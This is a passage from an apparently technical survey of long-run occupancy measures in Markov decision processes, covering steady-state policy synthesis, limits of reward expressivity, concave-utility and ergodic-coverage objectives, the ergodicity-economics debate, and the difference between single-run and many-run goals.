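Over a long run, an agent enters each state as often as it leaves it, give or take one visit. The occupancy x(s, a) therefore satisfies a balance equation for every state s′:

Σ x(s′, a) = Σ x(s, a) p(s′ | s, a).

The left side, summed over actions, is the share of time spent in s′. The right side, summed over all pairs of state and action, is the share of steps that lead into s′. The shares must also be nonnegative and add up to 1.

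For the machine with a gentle and a hard setting, there are three shares: x_G and x_H for running at each setting, and x_B for repair. Breakdowns have to balance repairs, so

0.1x_G + 0.3x_H = 0.3x_B and x_G + x_H + x_B = 1.

Two equations in three unknowns describe a line, and because shares can't be negative, only a segment of it is allowed. One end of the segment, (0.75, 0, 0.25), is the occupancy of "always gentle", and the other, (0, 0.5, 0.5), is the occupancy of "always hard". With more states and actions, similar equations and inequalities describe a polytope, a flat-sided solid in several dimensions. In a unichain MDP, every point of the polytope is the occupancy of some stationary policy, and the corners are the occupancies of the deterministic policies.

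To read a policy off an occupancy, divide each pair's share by the total share of its state:

π(a | s) = x(s, a) / Σ x(s, b), summed over all actions b.

Averaging two policies can give a different occupancy from averaging their occupancies. The midpoint of the machine's segment is (0.375, 0.25, 0.375), and the policy that produces it picks the hard setting in 0.25/0.625, or 40%, of running hours. Tossing a fair coin between the settings gives a different point, (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), because the hard setting brings on repairs sooner.

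### Bounds on shares of time

Average reward and shares of time are both linear in x, so a computer can maximize one while keeping the other within bounds by solving a linear programme. Velasquez (2019), in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control*, calls this problem steady-state policy synthesis. The programme is to maximize

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to the balance equations and to bounds such as "the share of time in region L lies between l and u".

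Suppose the manager has promised the maintenance crew work in at least 40% of all hours, so x_B must be at least 0.4. Moving along the segment from the gentle end to the hard end raises the repair share from 25% to 50% and lowers output from 7.5 to 7.0 units an hour. The best point is therefore the first one that satisfies the promise, (0.30, 0.30, 0.40), with 7.2 units an hour. Its policy picks the hard setting with probability 0.30/0.60 = 0.5, which is the coin toss. The only deterministic policy that keeps the promise is "always hard", which produces only 7.0 units an hour.

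Bounds often force a policy to randomize in this way. *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs* (Atia, Beckus and colleagues, 2020) cites a limit on how much. In a unichain MDP with k bounds, some optimal policy uses at most k more state-action pairs than there are states. The manager has one bound, and her policy randomizes in one state.

Velasquez's example is a stranded robot on a map of 16 squares. It must spend at least 70% of its time at four communication links, and between 1% and 10% at the point where a rescue ship may arrive. It must stay out of three radioactive squares, and it earns a reward for recharging its batteries. Under the computed policy, the robot spends 71.0% of its time at the links and 1.8% at the rescue point, and it picks its direction at random in most squares.

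Velasquez proved that the problem takes polynomial time if the policy may randomize, and solved models with more than 10,000 states. If the policy must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* handles that case by adding a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. An action can have a positive share only if its variable is "yes", and only one action in each state can be "yes". The result is an integer linear programme, for which good solvers exist.

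### When the solution and the policy disagree

The polynomial-time result covers only policies that keep returning to every state that isn't forbidden. Without that restriction, a solution to the balance equations can yield a policy that misses the target. Suppose a corridor joins the two rooms, and the designer wants the robot to spend half its time in each room and none in the corridor. A share of 0.5 for "stay in room 1" and 0.5 for "stay in room 2" satisfies the equations, but the resulting policy is "always stay", which keeps the robot in the room where it starts. Atia and colleagues use a similar example to show that, in multichain MDPs, the policy's actual shares need not match the programme's solution or satisfy its bounds.

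A robot can come close to the target if it leaves each room with a small probability at each step. If that probability is 0.01, a visit to a room lasts 100 steps on average and crossing the corridor takes one, so the robot spends just under 1% of its time in the corridor. *Steady-State Strategy Synthesis for Swarms of Autonomous Agents* (Jonáš, Kučera and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to show that hitting the target exactly requires unlimited memory, because the robot has to cross less and less often, like the guard who visited the distant gate.

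Atia and colleagues restrict the search instead. Their "edge-preserving" policies give every action a positive probability in the parts of the model that the system can't leave. Each such part then remains a single recurrent class, and the shares match the programme's solution. But the agent must sometimes take actions it would be better off avoiding, so they also define wider families of "class-preserving" policies, which can skip some of those actions and in some cases earn substantially more reward.

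The general problem remains tractable if policies can use memory. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-Run Average Objectives* (Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues, 2011) proved that deciding whether a policy can meet several long-run averages at once takes polynomial time, whether the averages are taken over many runs or within a single run. It also corrected an earlier paper's claim that policies without memory could always come arbitrarily close to the best averages over many runs.

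### Several agents

A factory with several technicians may require that at least one of them be at each machine for a given share of the time. Jonáš and colleagues show that planning for this is much harder than planning for a single technician.

Suppose two technicians walk back and forth between two machines, spending one hour at each, and start at different ones. Both machines then always have a technician. If each technician sometimes stays an extra hour at the first machine, at random and independently of the other, their schedules drift and they are sometimes at the same machine, however rare the extra hours are. Each is at the second machine at most half the time, so in the long run that machine is unattended at least 1/2 × 1/2 of the time, which limits its coverage to 75%. Policies that give every move a positive probability can therefore fall well short of achievable shares when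 there are two agents, although with one agent on a connected map they can come arbitrarily close to any achievable shares.

Finding a good plan is NP-hard even for two agents on a map without randomness. If the requirements apply to groups of locations and the number of agents can grow, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which most computer scientists believe is harder. Even checking a plan is hard, because the agents' cycles can have different lengths. For example, three technicians whose rounds take 7, 11 and 13 hours repeat their joint pattern only every 1,001 hours.

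Jonáš and colleagues therefore add agents one at a time. Once the earlier agents' policies are fixed, the coverage of each location is linear in the new agent's shares, so a linear programme can find the new agent's policy. They compared this method with a simple one, in which all agents share one policy, on 3,600 randomly generated problems. The new method needed 10.40 agents on average, and the simple one needed 16.65. The new method can miss a solution that exists, and no practical method can compute the true minimum number of agents for comparison.

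### Why rewards on states cannot ask for 75/25

For a single agent, the geometry also explains why rewards can't express some targets. The average reward Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) is linear in the occupancy x, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner or across a whole face. So every reward function has a corner among its optima, and any other occupancy can be optimal only if it ties with corners.

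Take an agent that freely chooses at each step whether to be in A or B next. If it spends a share p of its time in A, its average reward is

r_B + (r_A − r_B)p.

As with the fixed description lengths, this is linear in p, so the best share is at one end of the range unless the two rewards are equal, in which case all shares are equally good. Therefore, no choice of the two rewards makes 75/25 the only optimum.

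Rewards on actions help a little, because a reward for switching makes strict alternation the best policy, and that policy spends half its time in A. But the shares of time in A at the corners are now 0%, 50% and 100%, so a policy that spends 75% of its time in A can still only tie for best.

The limit applies only to targets that are not corners, and whether a 75/25 split is a corner depends on the dynamics. For the machine with two settings, always using the gentle setting produces a 75/25 split that is a corner, and a reward for output is enough to select it.

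A reward that depends on the last few states removes this limit. Suppose the agent earns one unit whenever it is in B after three consecutive steps in A. It can earn this at most once every four steps, and it reaches that rate only by repeating the cycle AAAB, apart from lapses whose share of time tends to zero. It therefore spends exactly 75% of its time in A and 25% in B in the long run. The state description now has to include the last few states, and the cycle is a corner of the resulting larger polytope. But this reward also fixes the order of visits, so an agent that picks A at random three times in four earns less even though it spends the same share of time in each state.

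The best-known results on this question are in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of trajectories. They prove that some tasks of each kind can't be expressed by any reward on present states and actions, and they give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward when one exists. They judge deterministic policies by their value from a starting state rather than by long-run averages, but linearity limits what rewards can express there too. For example, the owner of the vending machine on alternating wet and dry days may want it to sell the same product every day, and not care which. Whatever the daily rewards, the values of the two consistent policies add up to the same total as the values of the two that switch products, because each pair uses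 both products on both kinds of day. The consistent policies therefore can't both be better than both of the others.

### Objectives that depend on the whole occupancy

A linear objective can't single out a point inside the polytope, so researchers use curved ones. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026) treat several familiar problems this way in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*. In the table, ρ(s) is the share of time spent in state s, whatever the action.

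| Goal | Quantity to maximize |
|---|---|
| Average reward | Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) |
| Exploration | The entropy of x |
| Imitation of an expert with occupancy x_E | −Σ (x(s, a) − x_E(s, a))² |
| A target distribution p* | −D(ρ‖p*) |

All four are concave functions of the occupancy, which means a mixture of two occupancies scores at least as well as the average of their scores. Maximizing a concave function is the same as minimizing its negative, which is convex, so some papers call the field convex reinforcement learning and others call it concave-utility reinforcement learning. The term "general utility" also covers functions that are neither concave nor convex. Most of this work uses occupancies over a finite episode, or discounted ones that count early steps more, but the definitions also apply to long-run shares.

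Concavity makes the search easier because any occupancy that is the best among those near it is also the best overall. This holds only when searching over occupancies. Large problems usually require adjusting a policy's parameters instead, and as the coin toss showed, occupancies don't change in proportion to policies. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* that the problem is then generally no longer convex.

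### The gradient as a temporary reward

Lee, Eysenbach and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Exploration via State Marginal Matching*, train an agent to match a target distribution over states. They want the smallest divergence

D(ρ‖p*) = Σ ρ(s) [log ρ(s) − log p*(s)].

Near the current occupancy, a smooth function is almost linear, and its slope in each direction acts like a reward. Here the slope of −D is, apart from a constant that doesn't affect any choice,

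r(s) = log p*(s) − log ρ(s).

The agent receives more reward in states it has visited too rarely and less in states it has visited too often. Unlike an ordinary reward, this reward changes with the agent's behaviour. The method therefore alternates between estimating the average state distribution of all policies so far and finding the best policy for the resulting reward, which it then adds to the collection.

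Let the target be 75/25 for the agent that freely chooses between A and B, and suppose that its first policy spends 20% of the time in A. With logarithms to base 2, the rewards are

log₂(0.75/0.20) = 1.91 in A and log₂(0.25/0.80) = −1.68 in B.

The best response is to stay in A. Averaging the two policies gives a share of (0.2 + 1)/2 = 60%. In the second iteration, the rewards are

log₂(0.75/0.60) = 0.32 in A and log₂(0.25/0.40) = −0.68 in B.

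Staying in A is again best, and the average over three policies is (0.2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 73.3%. Two further iterations are in the table:

| Iteration | Reward in A | Reward in B | New policy | Average share in A | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | −1.68 | Stay in A | 60% | 0.078 |
| 2 | 0.32 | −0.68 | Stay in A | 73.3% | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.03 | −0.09 | Stay in A | 80% | 0.010 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.32 | Stay in B | 64% | 0.043 |

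The average overshoots and comes back, but each new policy has less weight than the last, so the swings shrink. After 100 policies the share is within one percentage point of the target.

Each new policy stays in a single state, so none of them matches the target distribution alone. Lee and colleagues therefore return the whole collection, and the agent picks one policy at random at the start of each episode. This works for short episodes. But in a run that never ends, an agent that picks "stay in A" stays there forever, so the target holds only on average over many runs. In this example, a designer can avoid the problem by having the agent choose A with the averaged probability at every step.

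Lee and colleagues also use the need for averaging to explain a weakness of older exploration methods, which give the agent a bonus for reaching states that are new or hard to predict. As the agent becomes familiar with every state, the bonus falls to zero, and nothing then keeps the final policy exploring.

Another approach produces a single policy. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, start from a method that learns, in advance, an optimal policy for every possible reward. Those policies may all be deterministic, but a curved objective can require a randomized one. In their simplest counterexample, one state has two actions and the goal is to use both equally often, but a deterministic policy always picks the same action. They add a bonus for unpredictable actions during training so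 that the collection includes randomized policies, then search it once they know the objective. They prove that, with perfect training, the collection contains a nearly optimal policy for any differentiable function of the occupancy. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the search will find it.

### Reward plus entropy

A target distribution can also be written as a reward with one extra term. As with Wentworth's utilities, any reward r on states defines a target

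p(s) = exp(r(s))/Z,

where Z scales the probabilities to sum to 1. Then log p(s) = r(s) − log Z. Substituting this into the earlier split of the average cost into entropy and divergence gives, with natural logarithms,

−D(ρ‖p) = H(ρ) + Σ ρ(s) r(s) − log Z.

Since log Z is the same for every policy, matching p is equivalent to maximizing the average reward plus the entropy of the occupancy. Ma, Yan and colleagues (2022) prove this for discounted occupancies in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via f-Advantage Regression*, but the algebra requires only that ρ be a probability distribution.

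For a 75/25 target, set r_A = ln 3, or about 1.10, and r_B = 0. The reward alone would keep the agent in A, as the fixed costs did in Wentworth's description-length version. With the entropy term, the slope of the total in p is

ln 3 − ln(p/(1 − p)),

which is zero only when p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75 is the unique optimum. The scale of the reward now affects behaviour too, since doubling it moves the optimum to 90/10. Sikchi, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *Score Models for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, include this scale as a parameter α. Matching exp(αr) is equivalent to maximizing the reward plus 1/α times the entropy, so a large α brings back the ordinary problem.

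The entropy must be that of the states. A popular family of learning methods instead rewards the entropy of the agent's actions, which can be very different. If ten of an agent's eleven actions lead to state A and one leads to state B, choosing evenly among the actions maximizes action entropy but puts the agent in A 91% of the time. State entropy is highest when the agent spends half its time in each state.

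A target may also be out of reach. The machine with two settings can run between 50% and 75% of the time. If the manager sets a target of 90%, the closest match is 75%, with a divergence of 0.13 bits. A target of 100% gives repairs a probability of zero. Every policy spends some time on repairs, so they all have infinite divergence and the objective can't rank them.

This matters when one turns a region target into a distribution. Ma and colleagues describe reaching a goal as imitating an expert who can teleport there and so spends all its time at the goal. Sikchi and colleagues note that a real agent needs time to arrive, and may then have to circle the goal because it can't stand still. Their target based on exp(αr) avoids infinite divergences by giving every other state a little probability.

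### Searching an area in proportion to information

Robots that search an area face the same problem in continuous space. If one part of a lake holds 60% of the expected information about a missing object, a robot might spend 60% of its time there. George Mathew and Igor Mezić gave this goal its standard form in *Metrics for Ergodicity and Design of Ergodic Dynamics for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), and roboticists now call the goal ergodic coverage.

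The divergence of the previous sections is useless here. A robot's path is a thin curve with no area, so after any finite time its distance from a smooth target density is infinite. Mathew and Mezić compare the two through waves of different lengths:

E = Σ Λ_k (c_k − μ_k)².

Here c_k is the time average of wave k along the path, and μ_k is the average of the same wave under the target distribution. The weight Λ_k is smaller for shorter waves, so the robot matches the broad division of its time first and the finer detail later.

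Suppose the information is spread evenly along a strip from 0 to 1, and the waves are cos(πkx). Every wave has a target average of zero. A robot parked in the middle matches the target for the first wave, because cos(π/2) = 0, but has an average of −1 on the second, so E is positive. If the robot sweeps back and forth at a steady speed, all its averages tend to zero, and so does E.

E is a convex function of the robot's time-average distribution, so the goal belongs with the curved objectives above. Mathew and Mezić also derived a steering rule that moves each robot in the direction that reduces E fastest, given where all the robots have been. As in Lee and colleagues' method, the robot moves toward places with too little coverage and away from places with too much. But here the path itself produces the coverage, and there is no collection of policies to choose from.

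Miller, Silverman and colleagues (2016) tested the idea on an underwater robot in *Ergodic Exploration of Distributed Information*. The robot sensed objects through their effect on a weak electric field and updated its map of expected information as measurements arrived. It estimated the objects' positions and sizes better than robots with standard information-seeking controllers, especially with distracting objects nearby. A controller that always heads for the most informative spot is like an agent with a reward and no entropy term. It can keep returning to a distraction, whereas a robot with a coverage target has to divide its time among all the promising places.

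### The theory in 2026

The linear programme needs the transition probabilities and a list of all the states, and an agent in a large, unknown environment has neither. Until recently, most guarantees for curved objectives applied only to small problems or assumed that exploration was already handled. Lin and colleagues give efficient algorithms for models in which known features of states and actions determine the transition probabilities through a limited number of unknown coefficients. In each round, their agent estimates its occupancy, uses the objective's gradient at that estimate as a temporary reward, and adds a bonus for parts of the environment it has rarely seen.

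If the agent collects fresh data in each round, the number of runs it needs to reach an error of ε grows like ε⁻⁴, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. A second version reuses old data and needs only ε⁻², so halving the error takes four times as much, apart from an additional error that depends on the class of policies. These rates match the known ones for ordinary rewards in the same kind of model, so by this measure a curved objective needn't take more data than a linear one. The result still describes a mixture of policies, with one picked at random for each episode.

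Liu and colleagues study the case where the designer's objective is slightly wrong. Their algorithms search for a policy that does well under the worst objective in a given set, and they tested one of them on the safety training of a language model. The guarantees are weaker than Lin and colleagues'. Because the problem isn't convex in the policy's parameters, the algorithms are guaranteed only to approach a point where small changes stop helping, and a better policy may exist elsewhere.

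Lin et al. assume fixed-length episodes, and Liu et al. and Bagatella et al. use discounting, so none of their guarantees directly covers a long-run share of time. A designer doesn't need these guarantees for a small MDP with known probabilities, because she can use a standard convex solver to minimize the divergence from her target, with the long-run shares as variables and the balance equations as constraints. In a multichain model, she still has to check that the policy she derives from the solution produces those shares.

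## Deciding whether one run or the average over many runs must meet the goal

The time average and the ensemble average agree for the manager's machine, so a goal about one machine is equivalent to a goal about a fleet. They differ for the supplier's mixed batch, so anyone setting a long-run goal for a system like that has to specify which average must meet it. This choice sometimes changes which policy is best.

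### A bet that gains on average and loses in the long run

Baumann and colleagues use a betting game in their 2026 tutorial to show how the average over one long run can differ from the average over many runs. A player starts with 100 units of wealth and stakes a fraction F of it on a fair coin. The player gains 50% of the stake on heads or loses 40% of it on tails, then bets the same fraction of the new total.

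If the player stakes everything, they have 150 or 60 after the first round, an average of 105. After the second, they have 225, 90, 90 or 36, an average of 110.25. Expected wealth grows by 5% a round, but three of the four outcomes after two rounds are below 100. One head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a run with equal numbers of each shrinks wealth by about 5.1% a round.

In almost every run, the share of heads tends to one half, so wealth eventually shrinks at this rate. To be ahead, a player needs heads in more than 55.7% of the tosses, and after 1,000 rounds only about one player in 7,000 has that many. The expected wealth is by then about 1.5 × 10²³. Nearly all of it comes from runs with around 714 heads, and the chance of getting that many is less than one in 10⁴².

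A smaller stake does better. Over one head and one tail, wealth grows by the factor

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²,

which is highest at F = 0.25. Gamblers know this rule as the Kelly criterion, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly.

| Stake | Growth of expected wealth per round | Long-run growth of a single run per round |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0 |
| 75% | 3.75% | −1.9% |
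| 100% | 5% | −5.1% |

If the reward is the change in wealth, averaging it along one run would not find the best stake. With any stake below one half, wealth grows exponentially and the average reward per round tends to infinity, so a 1% stake scores the same as a 25% stake. With any stake above one half, the average tends to zero. The useful quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth. For a fixed stake, its values in different rounds are independent and identically distributed, so its time average and ensemble average agree.

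### How learning agents played it

Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, trained a widely used learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, to choose the stake. After 100,000 training episodes, they tested the policy in 100 runs of 1,000 rounds. They then repeated the experiment with two other training signals:

| Reward during training | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
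|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

Over a million runs, the first policy's mean rose to about 48,000 because the larger sample included more of the rare winners. The algorithm had learned to increase expected wealth, as its designers intended, but the policy it learned ruined most of the players.

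The learned transformation, the first of three remedies in the 2026 tutorial, is for cases where the designer doesn't know the rule that generates the rewards. The method uses the record of one run to estimate how the typical size of the next change in wealth depends on present wealth. It then builds a function whose slope is the inverse of that size, so that changes in the function's value have roughly the same spread at every level of wealth. In the coin game, the size of a change is proportional to wealth, so the slope is proportional to 1/wealth and the function is a logarithm.

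Neither transformed signal led to the best policy, since staking a quarter in every round would typically turn 100 units into about 50,000. The learned version's lead over the logarithm means little because results varied between training runs, and some agents with transformed rewards got stuck at staking nothing. The type of transformation also matters. Researchers on risk-sensitive learning often use an exponential one, but agents trained with its cautious form learned never to bet.

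The same team also tried the learned transformation on two standard control tasks, changing the length of a part between training and testing. It helped slightly with a cart that balances a pole. For a two-link arm that reaches for a point, only the agent with the transformation coped with the new length. The method needs a complete record of returns before each update, and it doesn't account for the fact that the right transformation may depend on the state.

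A second remedy puts the growth rate directly into the objective and estimates it with the geometric mean over a sliding window of recent steps. It also produced a winning strategy in the coin game, and it beat a comparable standard method at pole balancing and landing a simulated spacecraft. So far it works only when the agent has a finite list of actions, and it adds two settings to tune.

The third remedy leaves the reward alone and makes the agent face the same choice many times within an episode, carrying its wealth forward. Suppose the agent can either keep its wealth or bet all of it, and the bet loses with probability p. Betting gives a higher expected value when p is below 55.6%, but higher long-run growth only when p is below 44.3%. A conventionally trained agent stops betting at the first threshold, and repeating the choice within an episode moves its stopping point towards the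 second. Baumann and colleagues explain that very lucky outcomes are so rare in long episodes that the averages an agent sees are close to the typical result. If so, the remedy depends on limited sampling, because betting still gives higher expected wealth at p = 50%, and an agent that saw enough episodes would discover this.

### A robot that earns nothing once destroyed

The tutorial opens with another example, a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. A trip averages 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points on the direct route and 80 on the safe one.

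A robot that always takes the direct route completes 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, so its expected total never exceeds 8,910 points. Compared over the same number of trips, it is ahead of the safe robot in expected points only for the first 22. Compared over the same amount of time, it stays ahead for about 1,900 steps, because it makes two trips in the time the safe robot makes one. In the long run, it averages 0 points per step and the safe robot averages 4.

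The safe route therefore already has the higher long-run average reward, whether one follows a single robot or a thousand. The misleading figure of 89 comes from looking only one trip ahead.

Baumann and colleagues define two kinds of reward ergodicity. The strict kind requires the expected reward at every step to equal the time average of almost every run. The direct route is not ergodic in this sense, because the first trip has an expected reward of 89.1 and the time average is zero. The asymptotic kind only requires the expected reward to approach the time average as the number of steps grows, which it does for the direct route. Baumann and colleagues prove that a policy is asymptotically ergodic whenever its chain is aperiodic and has a single recurrent class, which for the direct route is the destroyed state.

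In an example from the 2023 paper, a system jumps at random between two states and earns +1 in one and −1 in the other. The average reward per step tends to zero in almost every run, and zero is also the expected reward. Baumann and colleagues mistakenly class these rewards as non-ergodic because the variance of their total grows without limit.

Average reward gives no such protection in the coin game. It takes the expectation over runs before letting time grow, so rare winning runs still count, however unlikely they become. The expected average is infinite for every positive stake, and the expected total is largest when the player stakes everything.

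In a finite MDP with a stationary policy, the order of averaging doesn't matter. Rewards have an upper limit, so the expected long-run average equals the mean of the individual runs' time averages. The coin game is an exception because a reward can be as large as half the player's wealth, which has no limit.

Even then, the mean can hide differences between runs, as it did for the mixed batch. Suppose the company sends its robot permanently to either a small town or a big city, and one is more dangerous than the other. The policy that does best on average over the two places can be second-best in each. Baumann and colleagues recommend that the robot learn what works in the place where it is.

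### The dispute over ergodicity economics

The coin game comes from a larger argument about how people should choose under uncertainty. In expected utility theory, the standard account in economics, each amount of money has a subjective value for a person, and a rational person picks the option with the highest expected subjective value. If extra money is worth less to someone who is already rich, then under this theory it is rational to be cautious.

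Ole Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, thinks this puts the explanation in the wrong place. In *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011), he argues that a time average has a clear meaning because it comes from following one system through time, and that anyone who uses an expected value has to justify it. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), Peters and Adamou propose that people maximize the long-run growth rate of their wealth. They show how to write that growth rate as the expected change of a function of wealth. This function plays the same mathematical role as a utility function, but it comes from the way wealth changes over time. For the coin game, the function is the logarithm, so a player's caution can be explained without assuming any special psychology.

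Peters restated the case in *Nature Physics* in 2019, and the journal supported him in an editorial by Andrea Taroni. The editorial described averaging over parallel states as "the conceptual mistake we continue to make in our economic models" (quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *This 'fix' for economic theory changes everything from gambles to Ponzi schemes*, 2019).

Peters accepts the ensemble average when many players share their winnings, because each player then receives the average over players. In the coin game, two players who stake everything and split the total equally after each round see their wealth shrink by only 0.2% a round. With three players it grows by 1.6% a round, and with a very large group the growth rate approaches 5%.

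Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, object to both Peters's criticism of expected utility theory and his alternative. They argue that expected utility theory ranks probability distributions over outcomes, including those of a choice that a person makes only once. It needs no average over time or people, so it doesn't have to assume that the two averages are equal. They add that Peters's theory does need such an assumption.

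They also give a case where choosing the process with the higher growth rate seems wrong. Someone with $10,000 faces three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. Each round, process B multiplies wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10^(−200,000). B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving the person with $10 million. Yet A has the higher long-run growth rate, because the average change in log₁₀ wealth per round is −3 for A and about −19 for B.

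The example is decisive against using the growth rate as a goal for three rounds, but it doesn't count against using it for a very long run. Over 100,000 rounds, B's disaster would strike about ten times and almost certainly leave the person with even less than A would.

Alexis Akira Toda, an economist, makes a different complaint. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, works through the choice between a safe asset and a risky one whose price moves by random percentages. If the risky asset's expected return exceeds the safe one's by m and its volatility is σ, maximizing long-run growth means holding a share of

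m/σ²

in the risky asset. Under a common form of expected utility, the share is m/(γσ²), where γ measures the person's aversion to risk. The two agree when γ = 1, which is the case of logarithmic utility. With m = 4% and σ = 20%, the growth rule puts all of a person's wealth in the risky asset, and someone with γ = 2 would put in half.

Toda asks how the growth rule applies to someone who also earns a salary and spends money, and finds no answer in Peters's work. This is a serious gap, since most people want to spend their wealth as well as increase it. But Toda's charge of "pseudoscience" is too strong. He accepts that the portfolio rule is testable, and it makes a more specific prediction than its rival, which leaves γ to be estimated.

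In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe the programme as traditional growth optimization "with a new metaphysical justification" and argue that no general theory of choice under uncertainty can leave out psychology. In *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) say that Ford and Kay wrongly assume the theory applies only where no measurable uncertainty is left. They also cite laboratory experiments in which the two theories make different predictions and theirs does better.

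An early experiment by Meder and colleagues gave each participant about $150 and 312 choices between gambles. In one condition the gambles added or subtracted money, and in the other they multiplied it. People were more cautious in the second, as Peters would expect. Doctor and colleagues answer that the final payment depended on only ten randomly chosen rounds and had a ceiling of about $560, so wealth did not really grow by multiplication. They think participants were more cautious because gambles that multiply money are harder to assess. This explanation is plausible, so the result is weaker evidence for the growth rule than it first appears.

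A designer can pick a goal without settling how people make choices. The growth rate is a sensible goal for a single fund that someone will reinvest over a very long period, but there is no special reason to prefer it for a bet made once or for a pool of many bets.

### Distributions that no single run has

Goals about shares of time can raise the same problem even without unlimited rewards. Suppose an agent starts in a hall, enters one of two rooms with equal probability and stays there forever. Its goal is to minimize the sum of the squared shares of time it spends in each room, which is lowest when the shares are equal. Averaged over many runs, the shares are 1/2 and 1/2, so the sum is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. But in each run the agent spends all its time in one room, so the sum is 1.

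Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2025), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, use this example to separate two objectives. The infinite-trials objective averages the shares over all possible runs and then scores the result. The finite-trials objective pools the shares of K runs, scores them, and takes the expected score. For the two rooms, the expected score is

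0.5 + 0.5/K,

or 1 for a single run, 0.75 for two and 0.55 for ten. A designer with ten robots would come close to the even split, while the owner of one robot would not.

Whether the two objectives agree for every policy depends on the form of the goal and on the dynamics:

| Goal | Discounted shares | Long-run shares, unichain | Long-run shares, multichain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, such as an ordinary reward | Agree | Agree | Agree |
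| Curved, such as a target distribution | Can differ | Agree | Can differ |

For a linear goal, the score of the average over many runs equals the expected score of a single run, because the expected value of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected values. For a convex cost, such as the sum of squares, the expected cost of a single run is never lower than the cost of the average.

In a unichain problem, almost every run under a given stationary policy has the same long-run shares, so scoring one run or many gives the same result. Santos and colleagues prove this for any continuous, bounded objective. When runs can end in different recurrent classes and the objective is strongly curved, they show the gap is at least a constant divided by K. This bound is exact in the two-room example.

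Discounting brings the gap back even in a unichain problem, because early steps keep their weight however long the run lasts. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between A and B. Its discounted shares of A and B average 1/2 each, which gives a score of 0.5. In a single run, the shares depend heavily on the first few tosses, and the expected score is 0.526 at γ = 0.9. The expected score falls to 0.5025 at γ = 0.99, and the gap vanishes as γ approaches 1.

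Santos and colleagues also added a small probability of jumping from any state to any other. This made all their examples unichain, so the long-run shares in a single run matched the average over many runs. The fix works less well in practice than in theory. If an agent changes rooms once in a million steps on average, it will almost always stay in one room for a run of a thousand steps.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) lists goals with linear bounds among those for which the number of runs doesn't matter. A bound on a share of time looks linear, and it belongs on that list if it applies to the expected share. If every run has to satisfy the bound, the number of runs does matter. The agent with the watering can met its 25% requirement on average but not in the runs that ended in the fire loop, so it satisfied only the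 weaker version, the bound on the expected share.

### Why a single run can need memory

An agent that has to spend the right share of its time in each state during a single run of limited length may have to remember what it has done. Suppose it starts in A, can move freely between A and B, and has to spend exactly three of four steps in A. If it decides only by its present state, its best policy is to leave A with probability 0.45 at each step and always return from B immediately, which succeeds 63% of the time. An agent that remembers whether it has already visited B can succeed every time.

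A clock would be enough here, since the agent could go to B at step four, but not when chance affects the moves. Mutti and colleagues give the example of an investor who chooses between safe and risky assets and cares about the worst outcomes. The investor's best choice late in the run depends on how the earlier investments turned out.

In another of their examples, an agent has six steps to spread its time evenly over three states. The best policy for the average over many runs picks moves at random in all three states, and some of its runs are uneven. The best policy for a single run bases its moves on the history, without randomness, and splits the time evenly in every run.

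Making the whole history part of the state turns such a problem into an ordinary MDP, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. Three states and 20 steps give about 3.5 billion possible sequences. If the goal concerns only the shares of the three states, the counters described earlier are enough, and 20 steps can produce only 231 different sets of counts.

Using the many-run policy anyway does less harm when there are many runs. Mutti and colleagues proved a bound on the loss that shrinks like 1/√n for n runs, so quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound. They also remarked that the difference between one run and many fades when the runs are infinitely long. Santos and colleagues later showed that this is true of long-run shares in unichain problems but not in general.

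### Limiting the worst runs

Scoring each run and averaging the scores still lets good runs make up for bad ones. A designer who can't accept that needs a goal that also depends on how the scores are spread. *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that has to explore three rooms evenly but may wreck itself on the way to the third. If it tries to reach the third room, it either explores all three or gets stuck permanently, whereas alternating between the first two gives the same middling result every time.

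To compare such policies, the paper uses the entropic risk measure. For a cost z that varies from run to run, this is

(1/β) ln E[exp(βz)].

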